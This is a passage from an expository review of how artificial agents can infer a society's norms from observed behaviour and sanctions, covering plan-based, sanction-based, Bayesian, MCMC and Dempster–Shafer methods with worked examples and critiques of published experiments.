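A cautious observer of the two roads would not yet conclude that there is a norm. Young children tend to infer norms too readily. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. The children saw an adult do something with no obvious purpose, such as pulling a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. In one condition, the adult demonstrated the action directly to the child. In another, a stranger at a nearby table did it deliberately without addressing the child. In the third, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!"

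A puppet that had been "asleep" then achieved much the same result in a different way. The researchers recorded whether the child protested, for example by telling the puppet that it was wrong, showing it the adult's way or reporting it to the adult. In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, so that nothing suggested a proper way to use them. Each child had four trials, and the average number with a protest was:

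| Objects | Demonstrated to the child | Deliberate, by a stranger | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and natural objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidental ones. Whether the adult had addressed them made no statistically significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that many of the children inferred a general rule from a single action that a stranger had done on a whim, and enforced it on the puppet.

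However, children protested in only about one trial in five after a stranger's deliberate action with junk, although the researchers suggest that some may have been too shy to speak up. The researchers also counted commands such as "Not like this!" as protests, and a child who says this may simply want the puppet to copy the adult. They do not claim that children see a norm behind every deliberate act. The actions in these trials were arbitrary and served no visible purpose, so children could take them to be the way things are done.

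Oren and Meneguzzi's method also treats everything in a single observed plan as a possible obligation, but later observations should eliminate most of these candidates. An agent that acted on its first list before then would make the same mistake as the children.

### Shared plans, known goals and compliant members

Oren and Meneguzzi justify the shared plan library by saying that it reflects physical surroundings that everybody knows. This is reasonable for drivers on the same roads, but less so for a robot among people, because robots and people can do different things. A small robot that can roll under tables might conclude that a norm forbids people to cross the reading room that way. Members may also not take a route because they don't know about it or because it is crowded. Cranefield and colleagues say that an observer with no other information may have to assume that others are like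 itself, but this assumption is often false for an artificial newcomer among humans.

Some errors of this kind are harmless. If norms forbid using any road to a place, the method will wrongly infer that the place is forbidden, but an agent that follows the norms could not get there anyway.

Mistakes about goals are more serious. A traveller who went through c to buy bread provides no evidence about b. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that their results depend heavily on how accurately the observer recognises plans, and they assume that it always finds exactly one plan. The visitor to the silent reading room does not know the goals of the people there.

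The method can find norms against certain ways of pursuing an accepted goal, but even perfect knowledge of members' goals would not reveal a norm against having a certain goal. This is because the method generates alternatives only for goals that somebody pursues. If nobody in the library reads other people's private notes, and doing so would not help with anyone's errand, the prohibition on reading them will never appear on the list.

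The assumption that members always comply is also strong. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to respect a constraint; otherwise, the program may learn a weaker one. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) relaxes this requirement with soft constraints, which an agent may violate for a penalty. Soft constraints suit norms better because people do break norms, but a penalty on b looks the same as a dislike of b. Cranefield and colleagues instead estimate how probable the observed behaviour is when members comply only some of the time.

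In an open society, some of the members an agent watches will be newcomers who do not know the norms either. Compliance may therefore be lowest when many members have just joined, which is also when the norms are most likely to be changing.

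## Inferring norms from sanctions

A sanction is evidence that somebody disapproves of an act, which an observer cannot learn from the act's rarity alone. Twenty travellers who all avoid town b may be obeying a ban or avoiding a bad smell. If a resident scolds another traveller for going through b, the smell becomes a much less likely explanation, since people do not usually scold others for putting up with one.

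*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine. A program that watched them to learn how to make a good arrow might well ignore feather colour, because it doesn't affect how the arrow flies. But one man uses bright feathers and makes much longer arrows, and the others mock him. Their mockery is better evidence of a norm than seeing many arrows with dark feathers.

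### What a sanction leaves open

An observer cannot tell from the mockery whether the man's offence is the feathers, the length of his arrows or both. He is also the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village, so the others may dislike him for that and mock his arrows because they are easy to make fun of.

It is harder to tell which act a sanction punishes when the sanction comes later, as when a speeding fine arrives by post days after the offence. The offence may also be a failure to act, such as not paying. Even an observer who can identify the act may not know which rule it broke. A librarian who frowns at a reader for answering a telephone may be enforcing a ban on telephones, talking or any noise, and a visitor who wants to whisper to a friend needs to know which.

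An apparent punisher may also be enforcing a rule that nobody else holds, or may not be punishing anyone. Drivers, for example, honk to warn of danger as well as to admonish each other.

People can remove some of this ambiguity by saying what they object to. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study, compared punishment, messages and both together in a game where players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Punishment increased cooperation when players combined it with a signal of the norm. A newcomer should therefore learn more from a scolding than from a silent fine.

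### From sanctions to candidate norms

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, described in 2009 how an agent could work back from a sanction to the norm behind it. They developed the method further a year later, in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (2010). Their example is a park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and where a few agents shout at those who do. The later version works as follows:

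1. The agent records each event that it sees and who was involved.
2. It picks out the sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues call this a difficult problem and assume that the agent can already recognise a shout or a disapproving shake of the head.
3. For each sanction, it retrieves the last few things that the punished agent did, three in their example.
4. It discards very common events, such as walking, and looks for acts and sequences of acts that recur before sanctions. Those that precede a large enough share of sanctions become candidate norms. The sequences may include repetitions, since members might tolerate one piece of litter but not two.
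5. It asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is a norm and keeps those that the other agent confirms.

In the worked example, the agent has recorded ten sanctions. Eating, littering, and eating followed by littering each came before all ten, while littering followed by eating came before five. With a threshold of 50%, all four are candidates for the prohibited behavior, although the punishers object only to littering. Eating is a candidate because agents in this park litter only after a meal.

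The agent could have ruled out eating as a violation without asking anyone, by noticing how many others ate without being sanctioned. But it looks for candidates only among the events that precede sanctions, so it never uses this evidence. It therefore relies heavily on the last step to rule out actions like eating.

Savarimuthu and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated agents. Half of them littered, and five of the others were punishers. At each step an agent usually walked, but a quarter of the time it ate, and a litterer that had just eaten dropped litter half the time. A punisher that saw this reacted only 6% of the time. After 100 steps, "littering" and "eating, then littering" had both passed the 45% threshold for candidate norms, and agents settled on littering by asking another agent. When some punishers objected to littering and others to eating, the agents found candidates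 for both norms.

A stricter threshold does not necessarily make the result more accurate. In the 2010 simulations, which had four punishers among 100 agents, one agent found seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25% and three at 50%. At 100% it found only one, a ban on eating that did not exist. Littering preceded only half the sanctions in its record, possibly because agents could see only their own part of the park and missed some of the litter.

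Agents identified norms faster when they could ask anyone who already held a norm instead of only the punishers, who made up 4% of the population. But the agent they ask may confirm a norm that it has misunderstood or only heard about. Savarimuthu and colleagues did not test the effect of a rogue agent that punishes others at random. They expect the last step to expose it, because a newcomer can ask punishers for their reasons. That would expose a punisher with no reasons to give, but not one that lies or sincerely holds a rule of its own.

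Their simulations cannot show whether a learner would distinguish such a private rule from a norm of the society, because they begin with no norm. A few agents dislike litter, and the rule spreads as the other agents infer it from the punishments. By the definition of Malle and colleagues, the first agents to identify this norm were mistaken, because it did not become a norm until enough others had inferred it too.

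### Dropping a norm that nobody enforces

The agent also has to notice when a norm has lapsed. It repeats its inference every five steps at first. The interval grows by five steps whenever the agent finds nothing new, and returns to five when it finds a new norm or enters another society. If the agent no longer sees evidence of sanctions for a norm, it deletes the norm.

Savarimuthu and colleagues tested this with punishers that moved in and out of a society of 100 agents. All the agents had inferred a norm against eating by about step 225 and one against littering by about step 585. When punishers left for another society, the remaining agents could no longer recognise the norm the next time they checked. The paper does not report how long agents took to drop the norm.

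Agents that remembered the norms of societies they had left did better when they returned. On average, about 80% of them identified the norm, compared with about 50% of agents without that memory. They could immediately ask whether the old norm still held, while the others first had to wait for sanctions. The advantage depends on the punishers staying where they are, because a remembered norm may be out of date if they move.

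The rule for deleting norms has a serious flaw, because sanctions stop both when the punishers leave and when everybody obeys. An agent that sees no sanctions cannot tell which has happened, so it may delete a norm when the norm is working best. It would then discover its mistake by breaking the norm, for example by littering.

### A classifier trained on sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built an agent that also learns from the absence of punishment. Agents in their simulations punish each other with a beam. Whenever one agent has another within range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent sees all these decisions.

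Each agent trains a neural network classifier that takes a scene as input and estimates the probability Ψ that a member would punish the agent in view. Training reduces the average error across cases, where the error is −log Ψ if punishment followed and −log(1 − Ψ) if it didn't. Confident mistakes produce large errors. An estimate of 0.9, for example, gives an error of about 0.1 if punishment follows and 2.3 if it doesn't.

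The classifier then influences whom the agent punishes. An agent receives a bonus for punishing when Ψ is at least 0.5 and a penalty for punishing when Ψ is lower. In most of the experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus. The agent gets no direct reward for obeying the norm. It learns to obey because a hit from the beam freezes it for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for a while.

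In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, which lets the others see who is not contributing. The second game is similar, but has two kinds of pollution, and the group should clean up only one of them.

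Groups with the classifier coordinated better than groups without it in both games and earned more in total, even after losses from punishment. In the berry game, the leading colour covered more than half of the field on average. Groups with the classifier punished about as often as the others in the berry game and more often in the other game, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents must have used punishment differently. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because the classifier had amplified a chance pattern in the early punishments.

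Agents also earned more when every sanction was public. Those that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed earned less, but still more than agents without a classifier. A real newcomer usually sees only the sanctions they witness in person.

The classifier worked well only if it stopped learning at a fixed point in training. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell again. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but one of their explanations is that once punishment has suppressed an act, the network gets no further examples of it and stops predicting that members will disapprove, so the act can then return. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but the agent then can't learn about later changes in the norms, just as if they had been hard-coded.

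The experiment also differs from a newcomer's situation because the whole population learned at the same time, with no norm already established. The classifier used a single image for each case, so it could learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace, such as a change of colour.

Later researchers have turned to language models, which can understand a complaint in words. *Reading the Room* (2026) places them in a community that enforces one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing more than 400 words, and they have to infer the rule from how the community behaves. As with the hidden norms in Li and colleagues' test, the rules are arbitrary so that a model cannot know them from its training.

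### Why harmless rules can help

*Reading the Room* calls such rules silly norms, after the "silly rules" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A rule is silly in this sense if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone. The Awá's avoidance of bright feathers is an example, though it matters a great deal to them. Silly rules take effort to follow and enforce and bring no material gain, but they give members more chances to see whether others enforce rules.

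Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this benefit in a model where everyone knows the rules but not how many members enforce them. Members meet in pairs, with one as the potential victim of an offender from outside the group and the other as a bystander. The offender obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the offender obeys and loses 1 when the offender doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting to show that they would punish. Members can leave the group permanently at any time, and staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers and the loss from showing it is small enough.

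A member estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α is the number of punishers it has met plus a starting value, and β is the same for non-punishers. The starting values express its earlier beliefs. Starting values of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 60%, as do 1.2 and 0.8, but one meeting with a non-punisher lowers the first estimate to 59% and the second to 40%. A member whose estimate falls that far may leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules help an uncertain member because they let it observe many more bystanders between important meetings.

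The simulations covered 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In some simulations, 60% of members were punishers, but everyone had become unsure of this. About 75% of the groups where nine out of ten meetings involved a silly rule still existed after 250 rounds, with 50 members on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

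The benefit of silly rules disappears if members are already confident about how many others punish, because they then learn nothing new from the rules and only spend effort on them. It also disappears if members lose too many points by showing that they are willing to punish. With 60% punishers, a member gains about 0.1 points on average from each important meeting, since it is the victim half of the time and then gains 0.2. If nine out of ten meetings are silly, a punisher has to show its willingness ten times for every important meeting. If it loses 0.02 points each time, it loses 0.2 in total, which is more than it gains, but at 0.0005 points each time the total is only 0.005.

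The result also relies on the assumption that members enforce either every rule or none. If the people who complain about clothes were not the ones who would stop a thief, an observer who saw a dress code enforced would learn little about whether theft would be punished. People seem to learn about enforcement from watching others. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a 2026 study, examines whether people who watch others punish some violations extract general rules and apply them to new ones. According to its title, people adapt how they punish, but they could do so without correctly predicting who will enforce what.

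In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied a different benefit, practice. Groups of eight agents gather 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison takes 100 steps to act, then reduces the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. In some groups the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats it is marked by a change of colour that the others can see but it cannot. A punished agent loses 35 points. The punisher gains 15 if the agent was marked and loses 20 if it was not.

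Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effect came too late for agents to connect the two. Groups with a taboo on that berry did better, and groups with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, did better still. Early in training, the second taboo led to more offences and more punishment. Later, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Once they had learned to punish only marked agents, they kept doing so, whereas some groups with one taboo went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. The second taboo probably helped because finding an offender and aiming the beam take the same skills whichever taboo the offender broke.

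This did not always increase the group's total reward. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and after they corrected for the number of comparisons, the second taboo clearly raised total reward only in the third and fourth. Each successful punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, so enforcing a pointless rule may have cancelled out the later gains. The advantage tended to be larger with more agents playing at once, more kinds of berry or a slower-acting poison, but it did not grow steadily with any of these. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later reported in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that a second, harmless taboo improved overall returns.

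In the 2020 experiment, the designers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The experiment shows that a harmless rule can help agents learn to enforce rules, but not that agents would adopt such a rule on their own or enforce it without a reward.

A newcomer that learns from sanctions may have trouble telling silly rules from important ones, because members may punish breaches of both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such a newcomer may expect important rules to vary between societies as much as dress codes do, and that when it cannot obey every rule, it may break an important one as readily as a silly one. They also suggest that if many artificial agents joined a society and ignored its silly rules, the human members might have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce rules at all.

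### When nearly everyone complies

Sanctions are rare where members seldom break the rules, and Cranefield and colleagues name this as the main difficulty with learning from them. Effective sanctions make it harder still, because they deter the breaches that a newcomer would need to see punished. Suppose members break a rule once in every hundred opportunities and a lone witness reacts to 6% of breaches, like a punisher in the first park simulation. A newcomer would have to watch about 1,700 opportunities, on average, to see one sanction.

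In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, punishers show in advance that they would punish, so members can learn about enforcement without seeing a breach. A newcomer could look for similar signs, such as an inspector walking through a train where everyone has a ticket. In some places these signs are less common than breaches, and although they show that someone enforces a rule, they don't always show which one.

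More breaches do not necessarily help, however. Cranefield and colleagues tested the method of Savarimuthu and colleagues, alongside the one based on plans, on their simulated road network. When members nearly always complied, the learner inferred about eight norms from 20 observed journeys and accepted only 5% of the allowed routes. When members ignored the norms, it saw many more sanctions, inferred about 17 norms and accepted none of the allowed routes. Their description of the test does not mention anyone the learner could ask, so it probably had to treat its candidates as norms without checking them. Each sanction made it suspect several places that the traveller had just passed through, and it ignored all the travellers who had passed through the same places without being sanctioned.

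## Weighing compliance and violation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, lets a learner combine evidence from sanctions, the routes people choose, and the acts nobody punishes.

Suppose a library visitor wonders whether there is a ban on telephones. Before watching anyone, the visitor thinks a ban half as probable as no ban, so the prior odds are 0.5. Then a reader answers a call and a librarian frowns. The likelihood of this event under a hypothesis is the probability that it would happen if the hypothesis were true. If the frown is 20 times as probable with a ban as without one, the odds rise to 0.5 × 20 = 10. In general:

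new odds = old odds × (likelihood if the norm exists ÷ likelihood if it does not)

The new odds become the starting odds for the next observation. An event that is equally probable under both hypotheses, such as the silence of readers who have nothing to say, leaves the odds unchanged.

Cranefield and colleagues applied this rule to norms in 2016.

### Candidate norms and the hypothesis of no norms

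Their society is a map of places joined by roads. The places can stand for any situations, and the roads for actions that lead from one to the next. A norm can take six forms:

| When it applies | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| On every journey | Visit n at some point | Never visit n |
| On leaving place m | Go to n next | Do not go to n next |
| At any time after m | Visit n later | Never visit n later |

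The observer starts with a list of every norm of these forms that the map allows. It compares each one with the null hypothesis that there are no norms.

The observer uses odds because it cannot easily calculate a probability for each norm. That calculation requires a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, but several norms can hold at once. On the map with two roads, for example, a ban on b and a duty to go to c could both be in force. The odds of a norm against the null hypothesis require only two likelihoods, regardless of what other norms exist.

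Cranefield and colleagues gave every norm the same prior odds, 0.5. The exact value hardly matters to them because their agent ranks the norms and follows a fixed number of the top-ranked ones. It may therefore obey a norm that is less probable than there being no norm. They call this conservative, since the agent would rather give up a permitted route than risk a forbidden one.

### The likelihood of a sanction

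Three probabilities determine how much the observer learns from a sanction:

- *o*, the chance that somebody sees a violation
- *r*, the chance that a violation draws a sanction once somebody has seen it
- *u*, the chance of a punishment that has nothing to do with any norm, for instance because the punisher is malicious or has a private rule

The observer cannot tell a stray punishment from a real sanction. At each step of a journey, the likelihoods are:

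| | Punishment | No punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the norm | u + (1 − u) × o × r | (1 − u) × (1 − o × r) |
| The step does not violate it | u | 1 − u |

Under the null hypothesis nothing is a violation, so the bottom row always applies.

Suppose, for illustration, that a violation draws a sanction with probability o × r = 0.2 and that stray punishments have probability 0.01. When somebody punishes a step that would violate the norm, the likelihood is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 21. When nobody reacts, the likelihoods are 0.792 and 0.99, so the odds fall to 0.8 of their previous value. About fourteen unpunished violations cancel the effect of one punished violation.

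This removes a weakness of the older sanction-based method, which marked eating in the park as possibly banned because people ate before they littered. Here, every meal that nobody objects to is evidence against such a ban. A punishment for something else does not change the ban's probability, since that punishment would be equally unexplained whether or not the ban existed.

The calculation assumes that a sanction immediately follows the violation, so the observer will attribute a delayed sanction to whatever the offender was doing when it came.

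### The likelihood of a route

The other likelihood comes from people's choice of plan. As in the plan-based method, the observer has to know the traveller's goal and the routes to it. It assumes that the traveller first decides whether to comply, with probability *c*, and then picks at random from the compliant routes or from all of them:

likelihood of a route = c × (its share of the compliant routes) + (1 − c) × (its share of all routes)

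A compliant traveller has zero probability of taking a route that violates the norm. The formula can give more weight to cheaper or more pleasant routes, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted them all equally. If no compliant route exists, they assumed that a compliant traveller would have stayed at home.

On the map with two roads, let c be 0.99. If b is forbidden, a traveller takes the road that avoids b with probability 0.995, compared with 0.5 if there are no norms. Each traveller who avoids b therefore roughly doubles the odds that b is forbidden, and twenty multiply them by about 950,000. A traveller who goes through b divides the odds by 100, which cancels the effect of about seven who avoided it but does not rule out the ban.

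If a traveller goes through b and is scolded there, the journey is evidence against the ban and the scolding is evidence for it, so the observer multiplies the odds of the ban by both ratios. With the invented values, the odds change by a factor of 0.01 × 21, or about 0.2. The observer ends up less convinced of the ban than it was before the journey, because it was so sure that people comply. If it expected only 70% of travellers to comply, the factor would be 0.3 × 21, or about 6, which would leave it more convinced. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) found that people also thought a norm against littering less likely after a violation, and more likely again when somebody then enforced it.

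Where a traveller is scolded can also distinguish between norms that predict the same route, such as a ban on b and a duty to visit c at some point. A traveller breaks the ban as soon as they enter b, but breaks the duty only by reaching d without having visited c. A scolding in b therefore multiplies the odds of the ban against the null hypothesis by 21, while the odds of the duty fall by a fifth when nobody objects at d. A duty to go straight from a to c would remain tied with the ban, because a traveller also breaks that duty by entering b.

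### How well the method worked

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on the same random network of 35 places where the two older methods had done so badly. Seven of the 1,932 possible norms were real. The table gives precision (the share of the agent's routes that complied), then recall (the share of compliant routes that the agent accepted).

| Chance that a traveller ignores the norms | After 1 journey | After 5 journeys | After 20 journeys |
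|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% / 43% | 60% / 86% | 65% / 96% |
| 30% | 40% / 31% | 53% / 78% | 67% / 85% |
| 60% | 58% / 35% | 55% / 82% | 62% / 81% |
| 100% | 35% / 23% | 62% / 51% | 57% / 74% |

The method clearly beat the older ones on recall, as they rejected nearly every compliant route. Its recall rose to around 80% within five journeys in most cases. Even when everybody ignored the norms, so that only the sanctions carried any information, the agent accepted about three quarters of the compliant routes after 20 journeys.

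When nearly everyone complied, precision was only 63% after one journey and 65% after twenty, so the agent would still have broken a norm on about one trip in three. The extra observations made the agent less restrictive but not noticeably safer. There were only seven real norms, so at least eleven of the 18 it followed in almost every run were not real. Most of these extra norms seem to have restricted very little, since recall was high. But the low precision means that the agent had missed some norms that mattered.

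In a short 2015 paper, Cranefield and colleagues reported better results from an earlier test. When violations were rare, the agent complied at least 70% of the time with many norms in force, and up to 99% with few. In the later test, the number of real norms made no clear difference.

The paper is inconsistent about how much sanctions help. It concludes that they substantially improve recall, but when 30% of travellers ignored the norms, sanctions improved precision and lowered recall, possibly because stray punishments made the agent reject permitted routes.

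The test was also generous in setting both o and r to 0.99, so that 98% of violations drew a sanction. The network may have made it too hard, though. A later paper describes the network as a tree, a map in which only one direct route joins any two places. If travellers had no alternative routes, a compliant journey could not raise the odds of any norm. It could only lower the odds of candidate norms that it broke, so all the positive evidence would have come from sanctions.

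### Searching a space too large to list

The method needs a complete list of candidate norms in advance, so it can't be used with languages in which a norm can contain any number of conditions, such as "if you moved a red block and then a green one, put the next block on the left". *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaced the list with a grammar, a set of rules for generating norms.

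In their example, a robot arm clears blocks from part of a table. The blocks come in three colours and three shapes, and the robot can put each one in any of three zones. A norm may prohibit an action, or oblige the robot to use a certain zone after a certain sequence of moves. A permission can add an exception.

Each rule of the grammar has a probability, and these probabilities determine every norm's prior. The hypothesis that there is no norm has a prior of 0.5. Short conditions are more probable than long ones, and "any colour" is more probable than "red". The prior therefore decides between norms that predict the same behaviour. For example, a norm is more probable without a permission that exempts blocks its obligation never covered.

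The likelihood is calculated much as before. Without a norm, a block is equally likely to end up in any of the three zones. If an obligation leaves only one zone open, a robot that complies must use it, so a compliant move is three times as probable as without the norm. If a permission opens a second zone, a compliant move to either zone is only 1.5 times as probable. Cranefield and Dhiman assume that the observer knows how often robots ignore the norm, or has estimated it accurately.

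Nobody can calculate this for infinitely many norms, so the program takes a random walk among them. The technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, and works as follows:

1. Generate a norm at random from the grammar.
2. Pick a random part of it and generate a replacement, for instance by changing "red" to "any colour".
3. Calculate how much more probable the new norm is than the old one, given the prior and the observations. Correct for the fact that some changes are easier to propose than to reverse.
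4. If the resulting ratio is 1 or more, move to the new norm. If it is lower, say 0.3, move with that probability and otherwise stay. Then return to step 2.

The walk spends most of its time on probable norms but can leave a mediocre one to find a better one. If it lasts long enough, the share of steps spent on each norm approximates that norm's probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also lowered the prior of norms that explained the observations no better than having no norm, to keep the walk on norms relevant to the task.

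The robots had one norm to follow. After putting a red block in zone 1, a robot had to put the next block in zone 2, though a square block could also go in zone 3. Robots ignored the norm in 0 to 55% of runs, with three trials at each of twelve levels. Each trial used ten walks of 4,800 steps.

Up to a disobedience level of about 25%, the true norm or an equivalent one was the most probable. Above that, "no norm" was sometimes more probable than the true norm. With so much disobedience, the absence of a norm was a better explanation of the observations, so this result is not a fault in the search.

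An agent that followed the norm on which the walks had spent the most steps had precision between 77% and 98% and recall between 88% and 98% across all levels. These figures overstate how well the agent had learned the norm, because the norm applies only after a red block has gone to zone 1, and a robot that knew nothing about it would often comply by chance. If one of the five blocks were red, a robot that placed blocks at random would comply in more than 80% of runs, while the agent's precision at the 55% level was 82%.

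Cranefield and Dhiman also ran their program on the network of 35 places. When 1% of travellers ignored the norms, precision was 68% and recall 90%, compared with 65% and 96% for the earlier method. At 30%, the program did somewhat worse on both measures. Searching the space of possible norms without listing them all therefore reduced accuracy only a little.

However, the walks did not converge. A standard statistic for comparing separate walks should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. An agent can still use the best norm that any walk has found, but it cannot rely on the time spent on each norm to judge how uncertain to be. The program also does not yet update its conclusions with each new observation, as a newcomer would need to, and Cranefield and Dhiman leave this to later work.

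### One norm at a time

The 2016 method calculates each norm's odds as if no other norm could exist. Suppose the visitor is already almost certain that the library bans telephones, and a librarian frowns at another reader who is talking on one. The telephone ban fully explains the frown, so the visitor should learn almost nothing about whether talking is also forbidden. But the method compares "talking is forbidden" only with "there are no norms", under which the frown would be a stray punishment. With the invented values, the odds of a ban on talking also rise by a factor of 21. They fall again only if the visitor hears people talking elsewhere in the library without objection, and it takes about fourteen such conversations to undo one frown.

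The obvious remedy is to compare whole sets of norms, but the number of possible sets grows very fast with their size. A pool of 1,932 candidates gives nearly 1.9 million pairs and about 2 × 10¹⁹ sets of seven. Cranefield and colleagues suggest ranking single norms first and then considering which to combine. The grammar for the robot arm allows an obligation or a prohibition to be combined with a permission, but a library has far more rules than that. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) still handles many norms at once with the approximation of updating each as though it were the only true one.

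### Doing without known plans

In most real societies, an observer has no list of everyone's possible plans. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, tried the odds method on such a case, the dealings between governments. Their data came from one year of news reports, which a computer had sorted into 20 kinds of event, such as consulting, threatening and providing aid. They grouped these events into 513,906 sequences, each between two countries.

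Instead of using a plan library, they trained a program to predict the next event from those before it. This gave them the likelihood of each sequence if there were no norms. They counted disapproval, rejection and a reduction in relations as sanctions. They also used the data to estimate separate rates of compliance and sanctioning for each candidate norm, whereas the 2016 method used the same rates for all norms.

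Of 1,640 candidate norms, 173 had odds above 1. An obligation to consult the other country had the highest odds. Governments complied with it in 22.5% of sequences, and about 1% of violations led to a sanction.

By the definition of Malle and colleagues, a rule that members mostly break and hardly ever enforce is a poor candidate for a norm. This rule scored so highly because the null hypothesis is easy to outperform. The model with the norm predicts sequences that contain a consultation separately from those that do not, which could improve the predictions whether or not any government feels obliged to consult. Murali and colleagues ruled out chance by generating 58 artificial data sets without norms, none of which showed the improvement. It could still come from a regularity that nobody regards as binding. Murali and colleagues see the sanctions as some reason to think the norms are real,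 and say that social scientists need to validate the findings. But governments criticise one another for many reasons, so even the few sanctions may have been about something else.

### One rate for everybody

The 2016 method assumes that the chances of being seen, sanctioned or punished for no good reason are the same for every member and every norm. If those chances are set wrongly, more observation can make the learner more confident of the wrong answer. With the settings from the experiments, one punished violation multiplies the odds that a norm exists by about 98, and one unpunished violation divides them by about 50. If fewer than about 46% of violations are punished, the sanctions therefore count as evidence against a norm that does exist. In a park where people react to 6% of littering, the evidence from sanctions would convince this learner that littering is allowed.

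Punishers also differ in how often they scold people for no reason. If a visitor knows that one regular does this a fifth of the time, a scolding from him should raise the odds of a norm by a factor of only 1.8 instead of 21, with the other invented values unchanged. The visitor usually has to infer both the punisher's character and the norm from the same events.

People use punishment to judge the act and the authority at the same time. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 358 participants stories about imaginary societies in which an authority catches a person doing something, such as "daxing", and decides whether to take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". Participants who knew nothing about daxing thought it more wrong if the authority punished it, and more wrong still if the punishment was harsh. The effect was much weaker when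 the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice. When participants already believed the act was harmless, they took the punishment mainly as a sign that the authority was biased against the person.

Radkani and colleagues reproduced these judgements with a Bayesian model in which the observer is jointly uncertain about the act's wrongness and the authority's motives. Participants judged how wrong an act was, which is not quite the same as whether a norm forbids it, but a newcomer who sees a scolding faces the same ambiguity. Cranefield and colleagues suggest a simpler correction that gives less weight to members who often punish trustworthy people and more to those who punish untrustworthy ones, though the newcomer must first find out whom to trust.

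## Combining sources of unequal reliability

A newcomer who can't yet tell whom to trust may have too little evidence to put a sensible probability on each possible norm. Several researchers have therefore used Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. The statistician Arthur Dempster began the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

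### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a list of answers, exactly one of which is true. For a norm, the answers are the three deontic statuses: obligatory, optional and forbidden. The learner divides a total mass of 1 among sets of these answers. Mass on a single answer supports that answer, while mass on a set of two supports the claim that one of them is true, without favouring either. Mass on all three favours none of them, so it measures the learner's ignorance.

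*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) gives the example of a child visiting a steakhouse for the first time. Another child throws peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. Throwing shells is probably not forbidden there, but it could be either obligatory or optional. As an illustration with invented numbers, the visiting child might assign a mass of 0.6 to the set {obligatory, optional} and the remaining 0.4 to {obligatory, optional, forbidden}, in case the adults just didn't notice.

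Two numbers then describe how well the evidence supports any claim:

- **Belief** is the total mass on sets that lie entirely within the claim.
- **Plausibility** is the total mass on sets that overlap with the claim. It equals 1 minus the belief in the claim's opposite.

Belief and plausibility together form a belief interval. "Not forbidden" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, so its interval is [0.6, 1]. "Forbidden" has the interval [0, 0.4]. "Obligatory" has [0, 1], because the evidence is compatible with it but does not specifically support it.

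The intervals distinguish ignorance from evenly split evidence. A visitor who knows nothing about talking in the library puts all the mass on the full set, which gives every status the interval [0, 1]. A visitor who has asked 300 regulars and heard each of the three statuses from a hundred of them could put a third of the mass on each, which gives every status the interval [⅓, ⅓]. A learner that stored one probability per status might record a third in both cases, even though the first visitor should keep asking and the second would gain little from another answer.

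### Belief intervals for norms

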